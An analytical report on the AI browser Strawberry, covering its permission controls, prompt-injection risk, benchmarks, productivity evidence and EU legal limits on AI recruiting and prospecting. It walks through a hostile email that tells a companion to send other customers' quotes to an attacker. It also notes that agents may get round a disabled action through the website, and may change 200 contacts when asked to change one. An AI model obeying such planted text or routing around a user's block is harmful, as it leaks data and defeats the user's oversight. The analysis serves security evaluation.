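The 27 April release let companions work in folders on the user's computer. Once the user chooses and approves a folder, the companion can read, edit and create files there. Strawberry says a sandbox keeps it away from everything else. The companion changes the original files, not copies, so a mistake can still damage files in the approved folder.

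That release also reduced the number of requests. A menu beside the "Start browsing" button let users choose "always allow", "allow in this chat" or "ask every time". A new "Approve All" option let them approve several waiting steps at once, even steps of different types.

By July, users could set permissions for individual actions in a connected app to "Ask every time", "Always allow" or "Disable action". If a CRM offers the relevant controls, a salesperson can let a companion add notes freely, make it ask before changing a contact, and block it from deleting anything. This gives more precise control than turning approval off for the whole app.

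By late September, the documentation also described editable approval cards. Users can change an email's recipients, subject and text on the card before sending it. For Gmail, the card includes the user's signature. The cards build on an older feature: in October 2025, users could already edit some actions in connected apps.

The 16 November update changed how companions ask permission to run commands, the short pieces of code they use to work on the user's computer. A request now describes the command in ordinary words; Strawberry's example is "Read when this computer started and what it runs on". The user can click to see the command itself. Users can also now see exactly what "Always allow" covers. For a longer script, it covers only that script, so the companion has to ask again if it writes a different one.

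The same update added a switch for Macs called "Full host access", which lets a companion work outside the sandbox with the same access to files and the network as the user. Strawberry asks the user to confirm the choice, and the switch then stays on until they turn it off. Someone who turns it on for one difficult task may have forgotten about it when a companion reads a hostile page months later.

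### The launch claim and the documentation

In July, Strawberry's *AI permissions* page described an "Ask Always" mode in which companions would ask for confirmation "before every action". The company revised the page on 24 September. "Ask Always" now applies only to actions that have an approval control, and only if the user hasn't already saved a permission for them. Some actions, such as reading data in certain apps, can go ahead without a request for approval.

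Suppose the salesperson chose "Always allow" for CRM updates in May, then read about prompt injection in October and switched to "Ask Always". Under the revised rules, the companion still makes the next update without asking, despite the setting's name. To be asked again, the salesperson has to find the saved permission under "Permanent Permissions" and change it.

The company also revised its description of permissions for a single chat. In July, it said these ended with the session. It now says they belong to the chat, and that finishing a response or closing the tab doesn't remove them. The permissions may therefore still apply when a user reopens an old chat.

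Strawberry hasn't said whether the software changed or the July description was wrong. If the description was wrong, people who relied on it had less protection than they believed.

A month after this revision, the company said that companions pause, which is therefore accurate only for actions without a saved permission. In May, Strawberry had been more precise on its security page, where it promised confirmation for "protected and permanent actions" unless the user selects "Allow all". Even users who have saved no permissions can't easily look up when a companion will pause. The "Default" mode follows "standard permission rules for each action type", but the company doesn't list those rules on the permissions page.

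The launch claim also covers only actions that change something. If a companion can search a mailbox without approval, it can collect the data an attacker wants before the first approval card appears.

### A routine reads a hostile email

Suppose the Tallby salesperson has a routine that starts when a customer writes. The companion looks up the customer in the CRM, checks earlier emails and replies. One day someone claiming to be a buyer emails to ask for a price. The email also contains a hidden instruction to collect recent quotes to other customers and send them to an outside address.

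A recent model may well ignore the instruction. If it obeys, it may not need to request permission to read the earlier emails, since reading them is part of the routine's normal work. The salesperson's setting for sending email determines what happens next.

| Setting | What happens to the message | What the salesperson can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | It waits for approval | A card with the recipient, subject and text |
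| Always allow | It goes out, perhaps after a countdown | The completed run, if they open the history |
| Disable action | The connected email app can't send it | Probably a failed step or an unsent draft |

Under "Ask every time", the salesperson can stop the attack by noticing an unfamiliar address. This is harder if the attacker uses the hidden text to get the quotes included in the reply to the supposed buyer. The recipient and subject then look right, and the only sign of trouble is in the body, so the salesperson has to read all of it.

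If a salesperson has chosen "Always allow" and is away at lunch, the eight-second countdown is little use. The work trace can help them find the email that caused the problem, but it can't retrieve the quotes.

"Disable action", apparently the safest setting, applies to the connected app, but the salesperson is probably also signed in to the email website, where a companion could click "Send". Strawberry doesn't explain in its permissions documentation whether disabling the app's action also blocks that click. The separate approval for browsing could stop the companion, unless the salesperson has set it to "always allow". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies a request. So a companion could use the website to get around the setting even without a hostile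 email.

Disabling the action also stops the routine from answering customers. Strawberry suggests as a compromise that a routine read and draft, then notify the user before it sends or changes anything. This keeps most of the time saved on writing.

None of the three email settings controls what a companion stores in memory. If the hostile email contained false information, such as the name of a new contact for a large customer, the companion might save it and use it weeks later in a message that the salesperson has no reason to doubt.

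### How well people check requests

Approval protects the salesperson only if they read the card, and research on other agents gives reason to doubt that people keep doing so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and human review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had gone through without individual approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the requests gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a command that looked routine but ran whatever code a script contained.

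These figures show that approval requests can fail because there are too many of them or because people can't understand them. They don't measure how often approval works, because reports of problems leave out the times when someone prevented a problem by reading a request.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. The salesperson's approval of 50 emails in a row is therefore weak evidence that the companion deserves "Always allow". Some participants also described agents that did more than they were asked to do without exceeding their permissions. For example, a companion with permission to update contacts could change 200 of them when the salesperson wanted to update only Eva Lind's.

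Browser developers knew about this problem before companions existed. Strawberry builds on Chromium, whose *Permissions for powerful web platform features* warns against bombarding users with permission requests because this leads to decision fatigue. The usual remedy is an "always allow" option. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that these options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do without a check.

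A salesperson who approves 40 emails every working day and spends ten seconds on each would spend just over half an hour a week on approvals, which is tolerable. But if one email in 2,000 is the result of an attack, the salesperson will on average approve harmless messages for ten weeks before a hostile one appears. Ten seconds may also be too short to find one wrong paragraph in a long reply. With "Approve All", the hostile message could be one of several steps approved with a single click.

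Much of this research concerns programmers, whereas Strawberry is meant for non-technical teams. A salesperson can judge an email to a customer better than most people can judge a line of code, so an editable email card is probably a better safeguard than a typical permission request from a coding agent. But a salesperson is less able than a programmer to judge commands that run on the computer.

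The plain-language descriptions introduced in November should help, but Strawberry doesn't say what produces them. If the companion's own model writes them, a prompt injection that causes the model to issue a harmful command could also cause it to describe that command as harmless.

Strawberry's *Security and control best practices* recommends starting with reading and drafting, and adding other actions only once the user trusts the results. It advises against "Always allow" for tools that send messages, change records, delete data, invite users or spend money. Before approving an important action, the user should check which account and app are involved, whether the output cites sources, whether the data is current and whether the action can be undone.

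Going through the whole list is sensible before deleting a customer record, but few people will do it for 40 emails a day. Following the advice on "Always allow" also leads to more requests and more fatigue. A team can avoid some of these requests by giving each routine less to do. For example, a routine that only summarises new emails doesn't need permission to send any.

### How Google and Anthropic add other layers

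Google and Anthropic also ask users for approval, but both describe several defences that work before a request reaches the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google checks its Gemini agent's actions.

One Gemini model reads the page and proposes an action. A second model, the critic, receives a description of the action but not the untrusted page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. The critic rejects the action if it doesn't serve the user's request. In the Tallby example, such a critic would compare a message full of other customers' quotes with the task of answering a question about price, and should reject the message. But the critic has less information than the first model, so a small change to an otherwise normal reply might still get through.

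Google also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component, which isn't exposed to untrusted web content, decides which sites belong on each list. At first, Chrome used a single list for both purposes. Chrome also checks web addresses that the model writes, because an address can carry private information to an attacker's site.

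On top of these limits, a classifier checks each page for injections while the agent works. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious security flaws they find in the system.

Anthropic builds more of the defence into the model. It trains Claude on simulated web content that contains injections and rewards it for refusing to follow them. Classifiers also scan the content Claude reads, and specialists search for new attacks.

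According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users can approve a plan that lists the websites Claude may visit, let Claude review each action automatically, or skip all approvals. Even after a user has allowed all actions on a site, Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or gives another service access. Anthropic also prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts, deleting things permanently and following instructions from emails or web content, regardless of the user's permissions. The rule against following such instructions depends on the model recognising them, so it can fail in the same way as Strawberry's.

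Automatic review reduces the number of approval requests, but it isn't fully reliable either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test called AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when requests were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic advises people to closely supervise work that involves money, important files or messages in their name.

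Strawberry lets users set permissions for individual app actions, which gives them more detailed control than a permission for a whole website. Its email cards let them correct a message as well as refuse it. The company says on its security page that it sanitises and validates everything it sends to its AI partners to reduce prompt injection, but doesn't explain how. Its public material on permissions and prompt injection doesn't describe a separate critic, an automatic limit on the websites a companion can use for a task, or a fixed list of actions that always require the user's approval. Strawberry may use some of these protections without describing them, but customers can't count on that.

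Google's way of limiting websites, which separates sites for reading from sites for acting, would suit a product that promises research across 200 company sites quite well. The companion could read all 200 but type only in the CRM, so a hostile page could still put a wrong name on the list, but it would be harder for the page to send the customer database elsewhere.

Anthropic also lets administrators of team plans specify which sites Claude may or may not open. Strawberry's permissions documentation describes settings that each user manages. In a team of ten, the company's protection may therefore depend on whoever has saved the most permissions.

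### The lack of an independent test

Strawberry names no outside security test on its security page, and neither Chen and colleagues nor *Voluntary Servitude* mentions testing the browser. There appears to be no published independent figure for how often companions obey hostile text. The company says it has a team of security experts and continually tests and updates its product against prompt injection, but unlike Anthropic, it hasn't published success rates.

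In May, Strawberry was working towards ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used security standards. An audit under either mainly examines how a company manages security, including who can access its servers and how it responds to incidents. A certificate would be useful to a customer's IT department, but it wouldn't show what a companion does with the hostile email in the Tallby example.

Tests of the underlying models are a partial substitute. Saban changed the models' standing instructions and concluded that the resistance came from the models themselves, so Strawberry probably inherits some of it from its suppliers. But the four products in *Voluntary Servitude* gave very different results on the same page, and each used its own instructions and software around the model. Strawberry can also switch models, for example during an outage, which could change a companion's resistance to the same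 email.

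## What is known about results in sales, recruitment, support and marketing

Nobody outside Strawberry appears to have measured how well its companions do office work. The public evidence consists of customer quotes, one detailed case study, some reviews and a benchmark that the company designed. Large studies of other AI tools in sales, recruitment, support and marketing give a better idea of what to expect, although those tools weren't AI browsers.

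### Customers' accounts

The most specific praise comes from Litsa D., head of talent at Float, who used a recruitment companion called Ryan. In a quote that Strawberry displayed in May 2026, they called 90% of the profiles Ryan found "spot on" and ranked Ryan above any external sourcing tool they had used.

The quote doesn't give the number of profiles. If nine out of ten were good, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, while 90 out of 100 would narrow the range to roughly 82% to 95%. The figure also doesn't measure how many suitable people Ryan overlooked, because a recruiter sees only the profiles a companion returns.

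Damian Pawłowski of lablab.ai reported getting more than 270 sales leads and saving at least ten hours with Strawberry. In May, his quote included "Cross-checked some and results are solid". By November, Strawberry's *AI teammates that work alongside you* had shortened this to "the results are solid", omitting that he had checked only some of the leads.

The company also cut a reference to 2025 from another customer's quote. All six quotes on the November page were already on the site in May, so they probably describe the agent that Strawberry replaced that month.

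The longest account is a Strawberry employee's interview with Ben Robbins, talent partner at the Stockholm company Tandem Health. Robbins used to spend 60 to 90 minutes on Monday mornings connecting with people on LinkedIn. Now a routine first looks through Tandem's recruitment system and suggests which open role most needs candidates. It considers how far applicants have got, since a role with two finalists may need new candidates less than one with 20 new applications. Another routine messages Robbins on Slack when a candidate has waited too long.

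Strawberry doesn't report how long the Monday work takes now. But after five or six months, Robbins had six or seven routines running and had extended the work to colleagues. People rarely keep a useless tool for that long, so this is fair evidence that one team finds companions worthwhile.

It is much weaker support for the slogan "AI Browser that saves your team >100h/week", which hunted.space reproduces from the Product Hunt launch page. Even if Strawberry eliminated a 90-minute Monday search, a team would need 67 such tasks a week to save 100 hours. The company doesn't explain how it arrived at the 100-hour figure.

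At the October launch, Maddock wrote that "hundreds of teams" used Strawberry, and named Lovable, Tandem Health and ElevenLabs. Lovable is not a fully independent reference, because its founder invested in Strawberry. Maddock didn't specify how many people in each team use the browser, how many of them pay, or how many stop after a month. The earlier figure of 10,000 was the number of places in the beta, not the number of users. Strawberry doesn't appear to have published a retention rate, the share of customers still using a product after a given time.

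In the launch comments, one person who had used Strawberry since the start of the year said a companion had checked 3,900 booking links on a large website. Another credited a companion called Founding Fritz with getting "basically all my work done". *How we run customer support at Strawberry* (Maddock, 2026) gives the same name for Strawberry's own first support companion, so that commenter may work for the company.

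### Reviews

Strawberry has few independent reviews. In June 2026, the *Strawberry Reviews* page on G2, a site where businesses rate software, had no customer reviews. Product Hunt's *Strawberry Reviews* page had 13 in May, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. An AI-written summary on that page lists speed, consistency and following instructions as the main weaknesses. These reviewers are unlikely to be typical users, since they liked the browser enough to review it on the site where it launched.

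A reviewer for Make Tech Easier who had tried Comet, Atlas and several others considered Strawberry the best AI browser, mainly because its companions could do more. But the reviewer noticed lag and heavy use of the computer's resources, and wouldn't give up an ordinary browser. The review doesn't include timed tasks or error counts, and it predates version 1.1. Strawberry (2026) rebuilt the underlying browser for that version and reported that it was more than three times faster.

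Consumer Reports spent several days testing Atlas, Comet and the Copilot Mode in Microsoft Edge, but not Strawberry.

### Strawberry's own figures

By early May 2026, Strawberry had published a comparison of its browser with Comet and Atlas on 12 tasks. Its browser scored 99.2 out of 100, Comet 90.8 and Atlas 73.3. The tasks resemble customers' work more closely than most public benchmarks do. In one, the agent had to find at least 150 leads on LinkedIn, remove those already in a CRM and add the rest to an email campaign. In another, it had to assess 100 fitness influencers for a marketing team.

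Google's NotebookLM, an AI research tool, graded the results, awarding up to 35 points for accuracy, 25 for source quality, 25 for completeness, 10 for insight and 5 for speed. If it deducted accuracy points in proportion to the number of wrong facts, a score of 99.2 would mean that at least 98% of Strawberry's facts were right. That is hard to reconcile with *WebLists*, in which the best agent found 66% of the correct rows on company websites, though with older models.

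One possible explanation is that the grader missed errors. An AI judge can check that a row names a head of sales and links to a source, but it can't detect that the person left last month unless it has the correct answer. Strawberry doesn't mention an answer key or a human check of the grades. It also reports no repeat runs, although it warns that exact scores would vary between runs and calls the numbers "directional, not precise".

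The company concludes from the scores of 99.2 and 90.8 that people can leave one tool alone but have to watch the other. The scores don't establish this, because none of the five grading categories measures interruptions, except perhaps speed, which is worth five points. Comet did stop to ask questions whose answers were already in the instructions, but Strawberry also asked a few questions before it began.

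The 12 tasks took Strawberry 43 minutes in total. The company's descriptions cover only 11 of the tasks and add up to more than 600 companies, leads, products and other items, so the browser spent about four seconds on each. Several agents working at once could explain that speed. Nobody did the same tasks by hand for comparison. The test is also out of date because Strawberry has replaced its agent and OpenAI has closed Atlas.

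On its page for talent teams, Strawberry claims that including a personal detail in a message raises candidates' reply rate from around 4% to 15–20%, apparently without naming a source. Strawberry's *How Recruiters Use AI Browsers for Candidate Sourcing* sets a target of a 30% reply rate and at least five first calls from every 30 people found. At a reply rate of 15–20%, 30 messages would bring five or six replies, so nearly everyone who replied would have to agree to a call to meet the target of five.

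Strawberry's *Automate your sales pipeline* lists tasks but reports no results. Maddock's account of customer support is more useful, but it also gives no figures on time, errors or solved cases. In it, a companion sorts new messages twice a day into routine work it may complete, replies that a person must approve, and sensitive matters such as refunds and account access. The team tests the companion's instructions on old cases and then on new ones before scheduling anything. Maddock cautions that "Handling more tickets is not the same as improving", so the missing figures would be useful.

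### How well agents do on general benchmarks

Current models do very well on many tests of computer and web use. The table gives high scores from 2026 for four tests.

| Test | What the agent does | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finds an obscure fact on the web | A short answer that matches the correct one | 93.3%, Claude Mythos 5 with several agents |
| OSWorld-Verified | Uses ordinary programs on a test computer | The right files or settings at the end | 85.4%, Claude Mythos Preview |
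| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Works through a newer set of computer tasks | Probably includes credit for partly finished tasks | 89.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | Completes a paid freelance project | Work that human reviewers judge at least as good as a professional's | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 |

The first two scores come from a June comparison by R&D World (2026), and the others come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Strawberry has not published results on any of these tests for its current companions. Its older comparison includes a score of about 78% on GAIA, a set of 466 research and reasoning questions that a program grades by exact match.

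BrowseComp is the closest of the four to customer research. Its questions are much harder than finding Tallby's head of sales, but each has one correct answer, whereas a request for "companies like Tallby" does not, and a wrong choice can look reasonable. The results offer some support for sub-agents. Using several agents instead of one raised Mythos 5's score from 88.0% to 93.3% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 84.3% to 88.5%.

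The OSWorld test is closer to work like updating a record, because a program checks whether the agent left the computer in the right state. But if an agent sends the wrong email in the test, no customer receives it. The agent loses a point, and the next task starts from a clean copy of the computer.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have changed the most. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, which uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. Human reviewers compare the agent's files with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at its high-effort setting in November. The next-best model in Anthropic's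 table scored 21.3%.

These projects are quite unlike Strawberry's typical work. They include architectural drawings, product design and animation, and many took the freelancer more than a day. The agent receives a description and files, then delivers a finished product. It doesn't have to keep a CRM tidy, notice that a colleague has already contacted someone, or respond when a customer changes their mind. A sales lookup is also far shorter than an animation, so 41.3% can't be used to estimate how often a companion would get a lookup right. But the rise from 2.5% suggests that any judgement made about agents in 2025 is probably too pessimistic now.

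Anthropic's table also includes AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work in which the top model depends on the scoring method. Fable 5.2 came first when graders used a list of criteria, with 66.1%. Another model narrowly beat it, by 1,800 to 1,785, on Elo, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons.

High scores can also be expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a different set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The average task therefore cost more than a month of Strawberry's $20 plan. A companion that looks up phone numbers will presumably use a cheaper model or much less of an expensive one, so its results may be worse than the record scores.

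### AI that advises a worker

The best-known study of customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, followed 5,172 support workers at a software company. An AI tool read the chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool to workers at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not have it yet.

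Workers with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality, while the best workers got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The tool probably spread the habits of good workers to their colleagues. Strawberry makes the same argument for shared companions. The study used an early language model, and a newer one might help experts more.

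In marketing, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,310 people created advertisements for a think tank, each randomly paired with either another person or an AI agent. Productivity per worker was 60% higher in the pairs with an AI, partly because those pairs have only one worker to count. They also wrote better text, but pairs of two people produced better images. The researchers then ran some of the advertisements online, where they appeared about five million times, and both better text and better images led to more clicks.

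AI companies also publish customer stories with impressive figures. Anthropic's *Apollo accelerates outbound sales at scale with Claude* reports 35% more booked meetings when sales teams used messages written with Claude. In recruitment, Anthropic's *Braintrust revolutionizes talent acquisition and career growth with Claude* reports 25% more applicants for job descriptions written with Claude. Neither figure comes with a sample size or a description of the comparison. If the keenest salespeople were the first to try the tool, they might have booked more meetings anyway. More applicants are an improvement only if enough of them are suitable, because someone has to read the unsuitable applications too.

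### AI that acts alone

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested more independent AI. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters assessed the interviews and chose whom to hire, which matches Strawberry's advice to leave hiring decisions to people.

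The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more staying for at least 30 days. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. This is strong evidence that an AI can do one well-defined part of recruitment without supervision. But a company can prepare carefully for a repetitive task like interviewing for thousands of similar jobs, while Tallby's search for one account manager on LinkedIn offers far less practice and no large group of past applicants to learn from.

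For sales, *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) describes randomized trials at a large online retailer. Fang, Yuan and colleagues tested seven uses of AI, including product descriptions and a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions. The effect on sales varied by task, from nothing to a 16.3% increase for the chatbot. Selling software to businesses is slower than selling to shoppers, and a bad message can damage a relationship worth far more than one online order.

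Companions fall between these two kinds of AI. The worker still decides when a companion drafts a reply and waits for approval, much as in the support study, but the companion acts alone when a routine runs under "Always allow". A team that reads every email before it goes out may not see the gains it expects from full automation, because reading takes time.

### The cost of checking

If a companion researched 200 companies and got 95% of the records right, about ten would contain errors. With nothing marking those records, a user might have to check all 200 to find every error.

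Suppose also that a salesperson needs six minutes to research a company by hand, half an hour to set up the companion's task, and six minutes to correct a wrong record. The table compares several ways of doing the job, assuming that whoever checks a record notices any mistake in it.

| Method | Setup | Research or checking | Corrections | Total | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 by hand | None | 1,200 minutes | None | 1,200 minutes | Depends on the person |
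| Companion, no check | 30 minutes | None | None | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Companion, full check at 2 minutes a record | 30 minutes | 400 minutes | 60 minutes | 490 minutes | 0 |
| Companion, full check at 5 minutes a record | 30 minutes | 1,000 minutes | 60 minutes | 1,090 minutes | 0 |

The companion saves almost 12 hours if checks are quick, but less than two if they are slow. If each check takes longer than about five and a half minutes, the salesperson would finish sooner by doing everything by hand. Checking time therefore matters more here than a few points of accuracy. A link to the exact page that names the head of sales may cut a check to seconds, but if the record contains a judgement, such as how well the company fits the product, the salesperson may have to repeat most of the research.

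Checking every record isn't always worth the time. At two minutes a record, the salesperson spends 460 minutes finding and correcting ten errors, or 46 minutes for each. That is too long if an error only means emailing the wrong person at a company that would probably have ignored the email, but it is worthwhile if the error would send one customer's prices to another.

Greater accuracy makes this choice harder. At 99%, the list has only two errors, and each takes more than three hours to find and correct. The salesperson will also find it harder to stay alert through 198 correct records. At some point it makes sense to accept a few mistakes, as teams already do with lists that people compile.

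The companion can reduce the work by marking records that may be wrong. If it marks 40, including eight of the ten with errors, the salesperson can check them in 80 minutes and correct the eight errors in another 48. Including setup, the job takes 158 minutes and leaves two errors. This works only if the marks reliably catch most errors, so a team should first check some of the unmarked records.

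None of these checks finds companies or people that the companion left out. Someone has to search again in a different way to find them.

### A test for one team

A team can learn more from a trial on its own work than from any of these figures. It could take 200 companies that it needs to research anyway and randomly assign 100 to companions and 100 to salespeople working in their usual way. Each salesperson should work on some companies from both groups, so that one fast worker doesn't skew the result. If the team already uses Claude or ChatGPT, the usual method should include them, because Strawberry has to improve on what the team does now.

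Everyone would then record the minutes they spend, including those on instructions, approval requests, checks and corrections. They would count time waiting for a companion only if they couldn't do anything else meanwhile. A colleague who doesn't know which method produced each record would check both halves against the companies' websites and count the errors. For recruitment, the team could also list in advance ten people it knows are suitable and see how many of them the companion finds.

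The team should repeat the trial with more lists over several weeks, because with 100 records in each half, five errors against ten could easily be luck. A longer trial would also spread out the time spent teaching the companion, which makes the first week look worse than later ones. For emails to customers, the team should also count replies, meetings, and corrections needed after a message has been sent.

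The team should also record the credits each task uses, since the savings Strawberry reports may not apply to its own work. But at the illustrative rate of 10 credits per company, 100 companies would cost only $10, even at the price for extra credits, so the salespeople's hours will probably matter far more.

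## Legal limits on hiring, personal data, recorded calls and website access

A business that uses Strawberry takes on most of the legal risk for what its companions do. Under Strawberry's *Business Terms of Service* (2026), the customer is responsible for every message, purchase and record change in its account, even when a companion acts on text that someone planted in a web page. The customer must also cover Strawberry's costs if such an action leads to a third-party claim. Strawberry's liability is generally capped at 12 months' fees, or $240 on the $20 plan, with exceptions such as gross negligence.

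### Hiring

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. Baker McKenzie's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) lists the recruitment uses in this class: targeting job adverts, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Using AI for decisions on promotion and dismissal is also classed as high-risk.

A hiring system can still be high-risk when a person makes the final choice. The European Commission gives the example of a system that scores applicants, picks a top five or labels people "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters can override it, but it is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* describes the same test: whether the AI meaningfully shapes who gets access to a job.

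According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, there is an exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision. Software that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify. But the exception never covers profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal traits such as performance at work. Scoring a candidate's suitability is almost certainly profiling.

In May 2026, Strawberry said on its security page that companions could source candidates, draft job descriptions and prepare interviews, but that it prohibited "recruitment decision-making". Strawberry's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since June, requires a qualified professional to review hiring decisions and forbids customers from turning the browser into a high-risk AI system without the company's written agreement.

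These rules can give different answers. Suppose Tallby's recruiter asks a companion to find 50 candidates for the account manager job, score each from 1 to 100 and list the highest scores first. The recruiter plans to contact the top ten.

| What the companion does | Strawberry's rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 50 people who sell software and saves links to their profiles | Allowed as sourcing | Uncertain, because the search already determines whom the recruiter considers |
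| Lists their languages and years of experience in alphabetical order | Probably allowed | Possibly exempt as preparation, unless it amounts to profiling |
| Scores and ranks all 50 | Requires written agreement | High-risk, even if the recruiter can change the order |
| Rejects the lowest scorers by itself | Forbidden | High-risk |

Under the May wording, the ranking looks acceptable because the recruiter decides whom to contact. In practice, 40 people lose their chance because of a number the companion produced, so the June wording is closer to the law. The "Candidate search" skill, which returns up to ten names with a reason for each, comes close to the same legal limit even though it doesn't use scores. The reminders that Ben Robbins gets at Tandem Health when a candidate has waited too long are much safer because they concern the recruiter's backlog rather than the candidate's merits.

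The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, test its accuracy, write technical documentation and register it in an EU database. An employer that uses one must follow the supplier's instructions and appoint a trained person who can overrule the system. The employer must also monitor the results, keep the logs for at least six months and inform candidates and workers' representatives.

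An employer that turns a general tool into a high-risk one takes on the supplier's duties as well. The original supplier must normally help with information and documentation, but the Act exempts a supplier that has clearly ruled out such use. This exemption probably explains Strawberry's clause. Tallby would have to document and test a system that it didn't build and can't inspect.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment. Until then, the ranking breaks Strawberry's contract but not this part of the Act.

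Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their voice, and the Commission treats job interviews as part of the workplace. A companion may summarise a candidate's answers in a recorded interview, but it may not rate how nervous the candidate sounded.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. A recruiter who always contacts the top ten of 50 ranked candidates without looking at the rest may have the same problem.

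### Finding and contacting prospects

Eva Lind's name and job title are personal data under the GDPR, even though Tallby publishes them on its website. Under Strawberry's *Data Processing Agreement* (2026), the customer is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and Strawberry is the processor, which handles it on the customer's instructions. The customer therefore needs a legal basis for each search and has to inform the people whose data a companion collects.

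Sales teams usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their interests against those of the person they want to contact. A sales director can reasonably expect an offer of sales software. It would be harder to defend a companion that also searches social media for the director's hobbies and family and uses them to personalize the message.

The duty to inform people is awkward to meet after a large automated search. Suppose a companion collects the names and email addresses of 200 sales directors, and the salesperson writes to 20 of them. The team must tell those 20, in the first message at the latest, who holds their data, where it came from and what rights they have. It must normally give the other 180 the same information within a month, even though the salesperson has no other reason to contact them. The law makes an exception where this would take disproportionate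 effort, but a team that has everyone's email address and software that writes emails would have a weak case for it. It is easier to collect 20 names at a time and delete the ones the team won't use.

In December 2024 the French data protection authority fined KASPR €240,000 over a similar product, a browser extension that supplied contact details for people on LinkedIn, including some who had chosen to hide them. The authority also found that for years KASPR hadn't told people it held their data. KASPR's database had about 160 million contacts, far more than a sales team would collect, but the duty to inform people also applies to small lists.

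Anyone can object to direct marketing at any time, and the sender then has to stop. A routine makes it harder to comply, because a companion that finds Eva Lind on Tallby's team page in March will find the same page again in April. The team needs a list of people who have objected, and the routine has to check it before adding anyone. Deleting Eva Lind from the CRM isn't enough if the contact details remain in a companion's memory or a shared file.

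Marketing email has separate rules, which vary by country. German law generally requires the recipient's prior consent, even for email to a business. Swedish law requires consent for email to private individuals but is more permissive towards companies. A salesperson in Stockholm could therefore use the same skill to send an acceptable message to Tallby and an unlawful one to a customer in Hamburg.

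Strawberry also makes customers responsible for telling recipients that AI wrote a message, where the law requires it. The AI Act provision it cites covers deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest, so it would rarely apply to an ordinary sales email. But a chatbot that talks directly to customers must make clear that it is AI.

CVs may mention an illness or a post in a trade union. The GDPR gives such information special protection, and Strawberry prohibits users from submitting it unless they have a specific legal ground and have decided that the browser is suitable. A recruiter who asks a companion to summarise an unread CV could break this rule.

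### Where Strawberry stores and sends data

In 2025 the company told Product Hunt users that it stored all their data locally. In May 2026 Strawberry said that it kept chats on the user's device, except for larger ones, which it stored for seven days with the cloud company Cloudflare. That description is out of date because chats have synced between a user's computers since 15 August, which requires a copy outside the first computer.

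Strawberry changed its contract before it changed the product. In the June data agreement, it told customers that it was moving more kinds of data to primary cloud storage. The July version of Strawberry's *Privacy and data controls* didn't mention chat history. By 24 September, the same page, now stored as Strawberry's *Privacy and data*, said that the company keeps chat history with the user's account and encrypts messages and drafts before saving them on its servers.

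The table combines this page with the June agreement, the June usage policy and the May documentation.

| Data | Where it is or goes |
|---|---|
| Saved passwords | The computer's own password store, such as Keychain on a Mac |
| Cookies and browsing history | The user's device |
| Chats | Strawberry's servers, with a search index on the device |
| Keys for connected apps | An encrypted database that Strawberry manages |
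| Larger chats and uploaded files | Cloudflare, for seven days according to the May documentation |
| Text and images that a companion works on | Model suppliers, which in May included OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Problem reports | Strawberry, with app logs and, by default, the chat and a screenshot where available |

Encryption protects stored chats if someone steals the files, but Strawberry doesn't specify who holds the keys, so it may be able to read the chats itself. It stores chat titles separately from the encrypted data, and a title such as "Reject candidate after sick leave" could reveal a lot on its own.

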